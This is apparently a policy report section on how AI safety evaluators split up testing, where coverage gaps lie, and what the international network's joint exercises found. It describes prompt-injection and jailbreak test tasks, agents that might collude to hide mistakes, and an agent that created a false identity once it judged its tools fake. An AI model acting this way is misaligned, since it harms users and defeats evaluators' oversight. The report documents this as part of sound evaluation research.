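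Hacking tests also have clear results, and competitions supply ready-made tasks and records of how long the first human team took to solve each one. Because Cybench was public, US AISI could adapt 40 tested challenges instead of writing its own. This convenience also encourages duplication, since the easiest way to start testing is to use the same tasks as other evaluators.

Biology is harder to test realistically, but multiple-choice questions are easy to mark, and evaluators can compare a model with human experts. UK AISI could therefore report that models had far surpassed people with doctorates in some areas of chemistry and biology. Evaluators have no similar scale for measuring, for example, how badly a model might weaken a person's judgement over several years.

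Mandates also lead evaluators to test the same domains. CAISI's mandate names cybersecurity and biosecurity as examples, and the EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess both. Developers also want outside testing in these domains. OpenAI must decide whether each new model has crossed its thresholds for hacking and biology, and outside results help it make and defend that decision. OpenAI reports that it had worked with CAISI for more than a year on tests in these domains, and that joint attacks on its protections against biological misuse led to stronger safeguards.

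Each evaluator therefore has good reasons to choose these domains whatever the others are doing, so the overlap can happen without anyone planning it. A new security company will find clients more easily for hacking tests than for tests of a risk that no developer has a threshold for. An institute with a small budget will find it easier to justify tests whose results ministers and companies already know how to use.

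### The case for overlap, including insurance

One argument for overlap is that evaluators have different interests. OpenAI designed its own tests, set the Critical threshold and decided that its models had crossed it. If an outsider reaches the same conclusion, people who distrust OpenAI have a reason to believe it. The calculation leaves out this benefit because it counts only newly found dangers.

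State bodies can also draw on national-security information, as UK AISI argues, so a government hacking test that looks like a duplicate to outsiders could include an attack method that no company has seen.

Overlap also means that testing in a domain can continue if one evaluator has to stop. UK AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after an incident it reported in August 2026. AISI strengthened its security and had resumed most of its evaluation work by October 1, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

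Other evaluators kept testing models' hacking abilities during UK AISI's pause. In September, OpenAI published its results for GPT-6 Astra, and CAISSI published its assessment of GLM-5.3. UK AISI published the results of its hardest test of GPT-6 Astra at least two months after the model's release, possibly in part because of the pause. If UK AISI had been the only evaluator testing for hacking, nobody would have tested a model with a Critical rating when it was released. A similar pause in UK AISI's self-replication tests would have been harder to cover, because few other Western evaluators have comparable tests.

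The calculation so far assumes that the first test always takes place, so it leaves out the second test's value as insurance. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance the first test does not happen. When it doesn't, the second test is the only one and gains the full 0.7. On average, an independent second test now gains about 0.31, and the tested domain must be 2.3 times as important instead of 3.3. The gain from a test with similar methods rises from 0.06 to about 0.19, and its threshold falls from 11.7 to 3.7.

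Insurance therefore matters most for the tests that otherwise look most wasteful. About three-quarters of the near-duplicate's value now comes from the times when the first evaluator can't work. An evaluator could provide much of this benefit by standing ready to step in, without repeating the test every time. But it would need trained staff, working tests and quick access to the model, all of which cost money even when they aren't used.

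Evaluators who test the same domain also can't back each other up if the same problem stops them all. UK AISI described its incident as one of several across the sector in which AI agents did things during evaluations that their operators had not intended. Shared software is another weak point. US AISI ran its 2024 hacking tests on Inspect, which UK AISI and METR also use.

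## Which risks no evaluator covers

Evaluators whose work overlaps can catch some of what the others miss, but this doesn't help in domains that nobody tests. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey of what evaluators leave out, compares what developers and outsiders publish about AI's effects on society.

### The study of social impacts

The study covered 186 reports that developers issued with new models, including system cards, technical papers and blog posts, and 248 sources published after release. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources and developers produced 17. In the other 20, a developer tested its own model alongside other companies' models.

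Reuel and colleagues scored the reports from 0 to 3 on seven dimensions. A report got 0 if it described no evaluation, 1 if it vaguely stated that the developer checks for a problem, 2 if it gave a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 if readers could understand how the test worked and what the result meant. Two people independently scored a sample of 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them.

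Developers averaged 0.77 and third parties 2.64. The table shows how many release reports addressed each dimension at all and how many third-party results the researchers found. One third-party study can test many models, so there are far more results than sources.

| Dimension | Release reports that address it | Third-party results |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and stereotypes | 61 of 186 (33%) | 465 |
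| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 93 (50%) | 1,388 |
| Unequal performance for different groups | 65 (35%) | 386 |
| Environmental costs | 77 (41%) | 154 |
| Privacy | 32 (17%) | 162 |
| Financial costs | 86 (46%) | 164 |
| Data and content-moderation labour | 15 (8%) | 0 |

Part of the difference between 0.77 and 2.64 comes from how the researchers counted. They gave a developer's release report a zero for every subject it left out, but they scored an outside study of bias only on bias and ignored the other six subjects. About two-thirds of the scores for release reports are zeros. Without the zeros, release reports average about 1.7, so developers still give much less detail than outsiders.

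Release reports averaged 0.56 for companies and 0.77 for academic developers. The overall figure for developers, also 0.77, is probably higher than the company average because it includes results they published later. Google scored highest among the large companies, at 1.30, followed by Meta at 1.18. OpenAI averaged 0.74 and Anthropic 0.51. Eleven developers, including xAI and Tencent, scored zero on everything.

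The emptiest row of the table covers people who label training data and sort through harmful material, often for low pay. Only 8.06% of release reports mentioned their work, and no outsider had evaluated it. Outsiders can't discover these workers' pay or hours by questioning a model. In a paragraph on crowd workers in its September 2026 system card, Anthropic commits to using platforms that share its belief in fair pay and follow its wellness standards. The paragraph gives no wages, numbers or countries, so it would probably score a 1.

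Reporting on environmental costs fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023, according to Reuel and colleagues. The fall appears to have begun earlier, since their quarterly average dropped from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.5 a year later. After a partial recovery in late 2024, it was 0.18 in the third quarter of 2025. Some quarters include only a few models, so the timing is uncertain. Reporting on bias also declined at some companies. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its latest release in the study.

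The researchers also interviewed ten people from companies and nonprofits that build models. One said companies report nothing about emissions because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". Another said that bias gets reasonable attention but isn't a priority, and that developers downplay it in the current political climate.

The study scored how fully tests were reported, not how sound they were, so a bad test can score 3 if the developer describes it fully, and a test that a company keeps private scores 0 however careful it is. It also left out the reports of UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research, because these concern other domains, such as biosecurity. The averages therefore don't show that outsiders do more testing than developers overall, and this autumn's system cards suggest that developers do more of the testing for dangerous capabilities.

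The searches ended in October 2025 and favoured well-known models. Few interviewees came from outside Europe and North America. Some of the researchers had also worked on models or evaluations that the study covers, though they say they applied the same procedure to all of them.

### Why gaps arise

Sometimes evaluators have no reliable way to test for a risk. Reuel and colleagues give this as one reason that 83% of release reports don't address privacy. A model may have memorised someone's address from its training data, but a tester doesn't know which of millions of addresses to ask for. Outsiders published 162 privacy results, so methods exist, but developers may not trust those methods enough to report the results.

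In other cases evaluators can't get the information they need. Electricity from a coal plant causes far more emissions than electricity from a dam, so anyone calculating a model's carbon footprint needs to know where the computers are. One interviewee said that some computing providers won't even reveal a data centre's zip code, so a developer that rents its computers may be unable to report its emissions accurately even if it wants to.

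A public body may also lack a mandate to examine a risk. In the opinion piece *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) wants independent researchers to examine data privacy and threats to the integrity of information, which fall outside the American testing centre's main focus on national security. The centre could probably do some of this work as part of its general task of writing guidelines, but it is not required to.

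The last cause is that no customer pays for the testing. An interviewee told Reuel and colleagues that businesses focus on toxic output because they worry about their reputations, and care less about bias and unequal performance. Half of the release reports address sensitive content, but only about a third address bias. Another interviewee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us".

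A gap can have more than one of these causes, and the obvious one may not be the most important. Measuring emissions is hard, but several developers published figures in 2022, so difficulty alone can't explain why reporting later declined. The cause also limits what can be done about a gap. Giving an institute a mandate to cover privacy, for example, would not give it a reliable test.

### Nuclear and radiological risk

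At least one government agency has worked on testing AI for nuclear risks, though few public evaluations mention nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that looks after the country's nuclear weapons, was already working with Anthropic in 2024 to test Claude for nuclear and radiological risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic later described a continuing partnership to assess whether its models could contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons. The NNSA keeps some of the information classified.

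The best public numbers come from a classifier that Anthropic and the NNSA built with help from the Energy Department's laboratories. It separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones, such as a student's questions about reactors. The NNSA spent a year attacking Anthropic's model to learn what a dangerous conversation looks like, and Anthropic then trained and tested the classifier on artificial conversations. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that it caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and raised no false alarms. These figures measure how well the classifier recognises a topic, but not how much the model could help someone who got past it.

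Evaluators test nuclear risk in secret, at least for one developer. It is less clear which recent models the government has examined. The table of contents in Anthropic's September card lists chemical and biological evaluations but has no nuclear heading, and none of the autumn's new models has a confirmed public nuclear test result.

Private evaluators would struggle to fill in the public record on nuclear weapons risks. In 2025 workshops with a Vienna research centre, experts told the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, that testing for weapons development requires deep nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The Forum's *Research Update* (2026) therefore concentrates on the theft of nuclear material and the sabotage of nuclear facilities, which outsiders can study more easily. A model might help with either by piecing together scattered public information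 about a site's layout, planning an attack, or writing messages to deceive the site's staff.

The Frontier Model Forum does not yet have a test for these abilities. Its *AI-Nuclear Workstream* aims to develop shared descriptions of the threats and ways to evaluate them. A possible next step is to design tests that use no classified information, which would let more evaluators take part, though nobody without a clearance could check whether the tests resembled a real attack.

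### Models used only inside a company

Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside assessors concentrate on biology, chemistry, hacking, nuclear risk and deception, and usually can't see systems that a company uses only internally. Since then, METR has examined internal use at four developers, and Anthropic has published its own assessments.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models. It also describes a review before staff start using a new model, and how the company monitors what models do internally. For several kinds of misalignment, Anthropic concludes that use by outside customers is less likely to cause catastrophic harm than use within the company. If this is right, evaluators who wait for a public release are examining the use less likely to cause such harm.

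METR had unusually deep access. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR saw a private version of the August report and internal performance data on unreleased models, but did not get unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast as before, depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times.

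Outside evaluators now cover some of the risks from the largest American developers' internal use of their models, but there is no confirmed outside assessment of internal use at other developers, including xAI and the leading Chinese companies.

### Interactions among many agents

Most tests study one agent at a time, although companies increasingly run agents in teams. Groups can fail in ways that a single agent can't. Two agents that are supposed to check each other's work might cooperate to hide a mistake. Many agents built on the same model might also misread an invoice in the same way, so that none of them notices the error. Researchers have raised both concerns, but evidence remains limited, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

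Shanghai AI Laboratory tested groups of agents for collusion and fraud in 2025. Anthropic covers some of this in the capabilities chapter of its September card, where multi-agent tests measure how well several copies of the model work together on tasks such as programming. These tests don't show whether the group would do something harmful. Mowshowitz's account of the November card includes the heading "The Anti-Swarm" among the alignment results, so Anthropic may now be examining harmful group behavior more directly.

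Interactions between different companies' agents are a clearer gap. A developer can easily run a hundred copies of its own model, but a realistic test of agents that bargain or trade online would also need competitors' models. The latest models have had no confirmed test of this kind, and no evaluator is clearly responsible for running one.

### Harm to users' mental health

Developers have recently begun testing for mental health risks. When OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model in October 2025, it created one set of tests for responses to users in distress and another for emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to the chatbot. An AI grader checks whether each reply breaks OpenAI's rules. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.2 did better than earlier versions on its internal tests of self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards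 arrive with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 release*. The company was facing a wrongful-death lawsuit over a US teenager at the time, which would have given it a strong reason to measure these harms.

Anthropic's September card shows that it also tests for mental health risks, but these tests assess the model's replies rather than the effects on users. A lonely person could gradually stop seeing friends while talking to a chatbot whose every answer would pass. Detecting that would require following people for months, and by then the developer might have replaced the model. UK AISI's randomised trials of emotional dependence come closest to measuring this, but there is no confirmed trial of the models released this autumn.

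### Smaller developers and less-used languages

Outside evaluators mostly test popular models. Reuel and colleagues found 134 third-party results on sensitive content for models from the Chinese company Alibaba, but only one for EuroLLM, a European academic project, and one for G42 in the United Arab Emirates. Alibaba had ten releases in the study and the other two had one each, so Alibaba averaged about 13 results per release, compared with one for each of the others. The researchers admit that their selection favoured well-known models but think the pattern is real.

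Focusing on popular models is partly a sensible use of evaluators' time, because a fault in one affects more people. But a small developer is less likely to have a safety team, so its model may get neither internal nor external testing. A little-known model may also be the main one available in a particular language.

Even a popular model may have had little testing in some languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) describes harms that appear when a current open-weight model is given non-English prompts and that English benchmarks miss. Evidence from one model shows that the problem exists, but not how common it is. The gap is only partial, because the international network has run a joint test in several languages. Anthropic's September card includes two multilingual capability benchmarks, but these measure how well the model performs in other languages, not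 whether it refuses dangerous requests in them.

Some studies find that automated attackers discover more weaknesses than people do, at lower cost, but Gaikwad also argues that this doesn't make human testers unnecessary. He says these studies measure how thoroughly an attacker searches a fixed list of harms, and neither a person nor a machine working from that list will find a harm that isn't on it. He proposes involving evaluators who use AI in different circumstances from the developers.

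Some developers don't plan to look for risks beyond those they have already listed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of companies' safety policies, gave one framework 0% for finding unknown risks. The framework mentioned no open-ended search for new dangers before release, by the company's staff or by outsiders.

### Concentration of power

The clearest gap is the risk that AI will help a few people or organisations gain excessive control. The EU's Code of Practice lists it among the subjects developers should consider, but no confirmed evaluation measures how much any current model adds to it. Reuel and colleagues left "authority concentration" out of their study because it depends on how people use a model.

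Evaluators do test some parts of the problem under other names. Anthropic's September card has sections on election integrity, political bias and influence campaigns, all of which matter to someone trying to seize or keep power. Backdoor searches could also help, because a hidden instruction might make a widely used model serve one person's interests. But a model could pass all of these tests and still be available only to a single government.

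Much of the evidence lies outside the model. An evaluator would need to know who can use the strongest systems, who can refuse access to others, and how many employees or soldiers a leader could now do without. Reuel and colleagues do include training costs among the criteria they use to score reports, partly because high costs keep computing power in the hands of a few organisations. Training costs roughly indicate who can build a powerful model, but not what they will do with it.

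### How to tell an untested risk from a secret test

Public documents can show that a test took place, but they rarely rule one out. Reuel and colleagues had a rule for scoring reports in which a developer stated that it had skipped an evaluation, but none of the reports contained such a statement. When a system card doesn't mention a risk, readers therefore can't tell whether anyone tested for it.

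Someone who read only the contents of Anthropic's September card might conclude that the company had never examined nuclear risk, although its nuclear partnership with the NNSA had been public for well over a year. Searching for a familiar term can also miss a test, since the same test might appear under "multi-agent", "swarm" or "collusion". The safest way to look for a gap is to describe the harm, list the tests that could detect it, and search for each one.

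METR handles secrets better. As well as disclosing Anthropic's redactions, it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know what kind of question the hidden evidence concerns. A government institute could similarly publish a list of the models and domains it had tested, without the results. Even that might reveal too much for nuclear weapons, but this seems unlikely for most other domains.

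Some findings never reach the public because researchers don't report them. Longpre and Appel write in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* that independent researchers often lack legal protection and a proper place to send what they find. Many therefore report nothing, or tell only one developer about a flaw that affects several. Company programmes that pay for flaw reports often accept only security problems, so a researcher who found that a chatbot gave dangerous mental health advice might have nobody to tell. Outsiders would then have no way of knowing that anyone had studied the risk.

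Some risks are more likely than others to be tested in secret. Governments employ nuclear weapons experts and have strong reasons to hide what they learn, so a lack of published tests is weak evidence that they don't test for nuclear risk. An evaluator would gain much less by hiding a test of how a chatbot behaves in Swahili. If nobody has published one, the most likely explanation is that nobody has done it, or at least not thoroughly.

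### When a gap is reasonable

Some gaps in AI testing don't need to be filled. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that nuclear security may gain more from testing the defences of facilities than from testing AI models. The main obstacle to getting a nuclear device is obtaining the material, which is protected by guards, barriers and monitoring systems. A model that explains physics well doesn't remove any of these protections. In biology, however, knowledge of how to make a pathogen can be dangerous without access to a protected site.

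This is a good argument for spending less on nuclear model tests than on biological ones, but a weaker argument for spending nothing. A site's protection depends partly on keeping its layout, transport schedules and security systems hard to discover, and models are good at collecting scattered information. The Forum says that assessing the risks is essential. It also represents the companies that would otherwise have to run or pay for more tests, although independent nuclear experts contributed to its conclusions.

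Other risks may be easier to test where people use the model. An employer that screens job applications with AI can compare how it treats real groups of applicants for a particular job, while the model's developer may not know that the employer uses it that way. Reuel and colleagues accept that developers often lack the knowledge to test particular uses, but they still want basic tests of the underlying model, because a bias in it can spread to every product built on it. Without those tests, many employers could each have to find the same fault separately, and some might miss it.

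Leaving a risk to a model's users is reasonable only if those users have the skill and a reason to test for it. A large bank probably has both, but someone who talks to a chatbot every evening out of loneliness doesn't, so emotional dependence is a poor choice of risk to leave to users.

A developer can also decide that some risks are too small to justify staff time. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) deliberately concentrates on a small number of catastrophic risks, and readers can see that choice and dispute it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that the developer whose framework scored 0% for finding unknown risks also left out nuclear and radiological risks, automated AI research and manipulation, without giving a reason for any of them. The developer may have had good reasons, but outsiders cannot judge them.

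## What the international network's joint tests coordinate

The international network brings together evaluators from ten governments, but the four priorities its members agreed on did not include deciding which member tests for which danger. The priorities were safety research, best practices for testing, common ways to interpret results, and sharing information with countries at every stage of development. The network would be a natural place to agree on who should fill the gaps in testing, and its founders did want to reduce waste. In November 2024, NIST wrote in a fact sheet on the launch that the network would help its members "harmonize approaches and minimize duplication of resources".

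### Members, name and coordinator

The network still has its ten founding members: nine countries and the European Union. France takes part through its own institute as well as through the EU. The American institute was its first chair.

Members dropped "safety" from the network's name and made the UK coordinator when they met in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government presented the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The coordinator helps shape how members measure AI, but the announcement doesn't mention any power to tell other members what to test.

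The network's new name, which refers to measurement, evaluation and science, describes its earlier work fairly well. Members had already run three joint exercises, each mainly a study of how to test models.

Members don't all describe the network's purpose the same way. British ministers talk about public trust in AI. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) describes the network's aims as practices that promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

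### The pilot of November 2024

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the first exercise on Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, using three public benchmarks. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) acknowledged that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal anything new, but the institutes wanted to learn how to run a test together.

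All three institutes ran the benchmarks GSM8K and SQuAD2.0. GSM8K consists of school maths problems. SQuAD2.0 tests reading comprehension and includes questions that the text doesn't answer, to see whether the model makes up an answer.

| Test | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, first result | 89.9% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Maths, after debugging | 96.2% | 94.8% | 96.4% |
| Reading comprehension | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

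All three teams gave the model eight worked examples in the maths test, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points below the American one. When the teams compared their code and the model's answers, they found that they had set different limits on answer length and used different rules for extracting the final result. Fixing these differences removed almost all of the gap.

The gap in reading comprehension scores came from the teams' choice of instructions. The British team gave the model basic instructions. The American team told it to reason step by step, spent extra time improving the instructions, and measured a score 9.4 points higher. Both scores are valid, but the American one is closer to the model's best performance. If the two governments had shared a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed the American test and failed the British one.

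The American institute also ran a third benchmark, MMMLU, in 14 languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. But the worked examples were in English even when the questions were not, which may have exaggerated the gap. Members concluded that they needed native speakers to help with such tests.

### The multilingual tests of February 2025

Singapore, Japan and the UK led the next exercise, which tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

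*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the members tested the models' safeguards. They started with 699 English prompts about violent crime, other crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks, and translated most of them into the other nine languages. Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on their own systems. Another AI model labelled each reply acceptable or unacceptable, and people who spoke the language then checked the labels.

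On average, one model gave acceptable replies 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. Safeguards were generally slightly weaker outside English. They were weakest against jailbreaks, where at least one model gave acceptable replies only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, however, both models did worse in English than in some other languages.

The AI judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese replies and 15.0% of Telugu ones. It often accepted replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. In one case, a user had a lock of a named person's hair and asked about testing its DNA. The model mentioned legal and ethical concerns but also explained what the test would need. The judge accepted this reply, but the human reviewer didn't.

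Some prompts had different meanings in different countries. Canada's institute, which reviewed the Cantonese replies, found that a prompt about copying T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* did not describe an offence in Canada, where the poem's copyright had expired in 2016. A reviewer who did not know this could have marked a helpful, legal answer as a failure.

The exercise also included hacking tests of Mistral Large. The UK ran the public benchmark Cybench and a private benchmark from France, while Japan and South Korea translated the tasks. The US and Singapore contributed advice and analysis. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no scores for these tests but reports that agreeing on the instructions in advance made the results quicker to review than in the pilot.

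### How members shared the work in July 2025

The third exercise was the largest, and it tested agents instead of chatbots. Its main purpose was to understand problems of method, not to measure what the models could do, according to Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The table shows who did what, based mainly on UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*.

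| Work | Data leaks and fraud | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Leading | Singapore | UK |
| Running the main tests | Singapore | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |
| Running variations | France, South Korea | UK, EU AI Office, Australia |
| Contributing tasks | France, Kenya | None, because the tasks came from public benchmarks |
| Translating tasks and reviewing results | Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea | – |
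| Analysing what the agents did | All participants in the strand | Australia, Canada, Kenya, South Korea, EU AI Office |

Nine members took part, and the United States is not on the published list. Neither Seah and colleagues nor UK AISI explain why. The exercise was published a month after the US commerce secretary gave the American institute new priorities. That change may have contributed to the absence, but there is no direct evidence for this. The UK-led strand still used the American institute's version of Cybench.

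*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines each member's role in all three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. There is no documented case of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. In July, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran and scored them. Canada is rich, so money alone doesn't explain the pattern. The published records don't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role.

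### Data leaks and fraud

Singapore's strand tested two anonymous models as agents. Model A was larger and closed, and Model B was smaller and had open weights. Each got 156 tasks per language, in English and eight other languages, with simulated tools such as email and file search. There were three kinds of task:

- **A malicious request**, such as finding a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused outright.
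- **An ordinary request with a hidden attack**, such as a file containing an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. The agent passed if it didn't carry out the attack but still did its job.
- **An ordinary request with a trap**, such as posting a set of tweets, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it left out the password or asked the user what to do.

Model A passed about 46% of tasks on average across the languages, and Model B about 23%. Model A did better in English than in other languages, but Model B did not.

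Model A did not necessarily cause harm in the 54% of tasks it didn't pass. In English, agents failed about 30% of the ordinary tasks because they couldn't carry them out, and many of these counted as safety failures. An agent could also pass because it was incompetent. Model B resisted hidden attacks better in Farsi than in English, and the Canadian reviewers suspected that it couldn't follow malicious instructions written in Farsi. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. France's institute concluded that a single pass rate for all three kinds of task is extremely difficult to interpret.

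Translation caused many of the practical problems. Members had to translate about 1,200 tasks and 1,000 tools and keep the two consistent. If a translator changed a customer's name in the task but not in the matching tool, the agent couldn't find the customer. Members also adapted tasks to local conditions. In the Hindi version, Singapore's team replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which made the task more realistic for Indian users but also changed it slightly.

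Some agents identified the tools as fake. One created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while advising people to use "such simulations responsibly and ethically". It might have refused if the application had seemed real.

Two AI judges disagreed with human reviewers, one in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. They did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues point out that the people best placed to notice these errors had the least control over the scoring tools. The French team found a flaw in the judges' instructions. The judges had to work out which of the three kinds of task they were looking at, although the evaluators already knew. The team wrote a version without that step.

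Network members reported different pass rates for what appear to be the same test runs. In the final report, Canada's chapter gives Model A a pass rate of 57.1% in English, while France's gives 60%. The gap is small and seems to have arisen after testing, possibly because the two institutes treated unclear cases differently.

### Hacking

The British strand tested two other open-weight models, E and F, on Cybench's 40 tasks and 79 easier ones from a benchmark called Intercode. The UK, the EU AI Office and Australia all began with the same settings, which gave an agent ten attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text) per attempt. Each institute then changed different settings to see which affected the results.

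Success rates depended far more on the benchmark than on any setting. With the standard instructions, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of Intercode attempts but only 10.5% of Cybench attempts, and Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%, respectively. Changing the instructions had no significant effect. Neither did removing one of the agent's tools, partly because the agents worked around the loss. Without the tool for running Python code, for example, they ran Python from the command line.

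Model E used up all its tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit produced almost no extra successes, because the model mostly repeated ideas that had already failed. Model F, by contrast, tended to give up early.

One setting that did affect results was temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. According to the detailed analysis, raising it reduced Model E's success rate but not Model F's. The report's key findings state the reverse, that Model F got worse and Model E was largely unaffected, and UK AISI repeats this in its summary. Either way, the practical advice is to find good settings for each model before the full test. But the discrepancy shows that an error can go uncorrected even when several institutes analyse the same data.

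Some of the tasks were faulty. The instructions for one named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was really called "encrypt.py", which caused four of one agent's ten attempts to fail. Another task needed a file from the internet that the test system couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. The agents could still have solved many of these tasks in other ways, so the faults don't account for all the failures, but they do make the models look somewhat weaker than they were.

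Researchers found the wrong file name by reading what the agents had done. Running the same benchmark in three countries would not have exposed it, because all three would have used the same instructions. The exercise is also weak evidence of how well results agree between institutes, because the main statistical analysis compared models, benchmarks and settings but did not include which institute had run the test.

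### From joint tests to written guidance

In a November 2026 paper, Adan and colleagues found no published exercise after the network's third, so the network appears to have gone more than a year without publishing a new joint test. Some pairs of members have since tested models together, as South Korea and Singapore did for data leaks and the UK and US did with Kimi K3.

The network has instead produced guidance. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out the points its members agreed on in San Diego, which the network published in February 2026. Members agreed that evaluators should decide why they are running a test before they design it, and choose settings that suit the purpose. Evaluators should check the results for faults, for instance by reading transcripts, and state how uncertain they are. They should describe each test separately, in enough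 detail for others to repeat it, and explain the main findings in terms non-specialists can understand. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

Members left five questions open:

- whether a test should start from a theory of how the ability it measures could cause harm
- what evaluators should prioritise
- what information they should share
- how flexible report templates should be
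- how to test a whole AI system instead of just the model

The question about priorities comes closest to addressing how testing is divided, but it concerns how a single evaluator should spend its time and money. France's institute answered that evaluators should start with quick tests and go deeper only if those show something. An evaluator could do this without knowing what anyone else was testing.

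In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and completed its first full guide, *Best Practice*. It is for third-party evaluators who use existing tests with automatic scoring, and much of it addresses problems that members had encountered in their own exercises. *Best Practice* says evaluators should record the settings, the company hosting the model and whether the model's safeguards were on. They should also compare AI judges with human reviewers on a representative sample, and investigate large differences between their scores and the developer's.

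The guide gives the most detail on tuning, the kind of work that raised the American reading score in the pilot. With a benchmark of 100 questions, for example, an evaluator might use three to explore how the model behaves, about 75 to improve the instructions, and the remaining 22 only for the final score. Scoring the model on the questions used for tuning could make the result too high, because the instructions might suit those questions and not others.

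The guide leaves out most of the harder kinds of testing, including tests of agents, safeguards, propensity and human uplift, and work that needs expert judgement. It also doesn't explain how to build a new test or interpret the results. It therefore offers little help with SecureBio's safeguard tests, Apollo's deception scenarios or UK AISI's simulated networks. According to UK AISI, members planned to agree on further practices after Seoul, particularly for agents.

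The guide may also encourage evaluators to repeat familiar tests. It advises most of them to start by surveying public benchmarks and to consider whether others have already published results on a given benchmark. This makes scores easier to check and compare. But many untested risks have no public benchmark, so a new evaluator that followed this advice would probably test a domain that others already cover.

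### Whether the network assigns domains to its members

The network's members have divided testing most clearly by language. Canada took Farsi and Cantonese, France took French and Kenya took Kiswahili, because they had people who spoke those languages. This left Spanish and Arabic out of both later exercises, although each has hundreds of millions of speakers. None of the network's exercises or documents makes a member responsible for a risk domain.

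The UK and Singapore show signs of informal specialisation. The UK ran or led the hacking tests in both later exercises, while Singapore led the work on other risks and then studied data leaks again with South Korea. But nothing obliges either country to continue, or to test a particular new model. The three exercises didn't cover biological weapons, persuasion or loss of control, so they don't show who would take on those subjects.

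The network's defenders could reply that members need common methods before they can divide the work. If Singapore tested every model for fraud and the UK stopped, British officials would have to rely on Singapore's numbers. In the pilot, two institutes got reading scores more than nine points apart for the same model. South Korea and Singapore later found even larger gaps between their results in their data-leak test. Until evaluators can explain such gaps, a government that gave up its own tests could badly misjudge a model.

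This argument was strong in 2024, when the institutes were new and had hardly worked together, but it is weaker now. In July 2025 members divided up languages, tasks and analysis while they were still arguing about how to score the results, so they didn't need to settle their methods first. A shared list of the models and domains each member plans to test would require very little trust and would help them avoid gaps even if their scores weren't comparable. There is no confirmed public list. Members may exchange plans privately, but outside evaluators can't use those to decide what to test.

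Shared methods can also lead members to repeat one another's mistakes. This risk is much lower when members agree on how to report a test than when they agree on which test to run. The San Diego points mostly concern reporting and quality checks, so members could follow them and still use very different tests.

Members also have political reasons to avoid the question of how to divide up testing. They have different mandates and keep some of their work secret, and a government may not want to depend on another country for a test that affects its national security. These concerns matter most for weapons and hacking. They are a poor reason not to divide up work on fraud, office agents or less-used languages, where members have already shared tasks and published the results.

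Assigning a member a domain would also achieve little if that member couldn't run the tests. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant in a joint exercise get direct access to the models and lead at least one strand. If the network made Kenya responsible for mobile-payment fraud under the July 2025 arrangements, for example, Kenya could write the tasks and review the answers in Kiswahili, but it would have to wait for Singapore to run the tests whenever a new model came out.

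## Agreements, contracts and funding that steer who tests what

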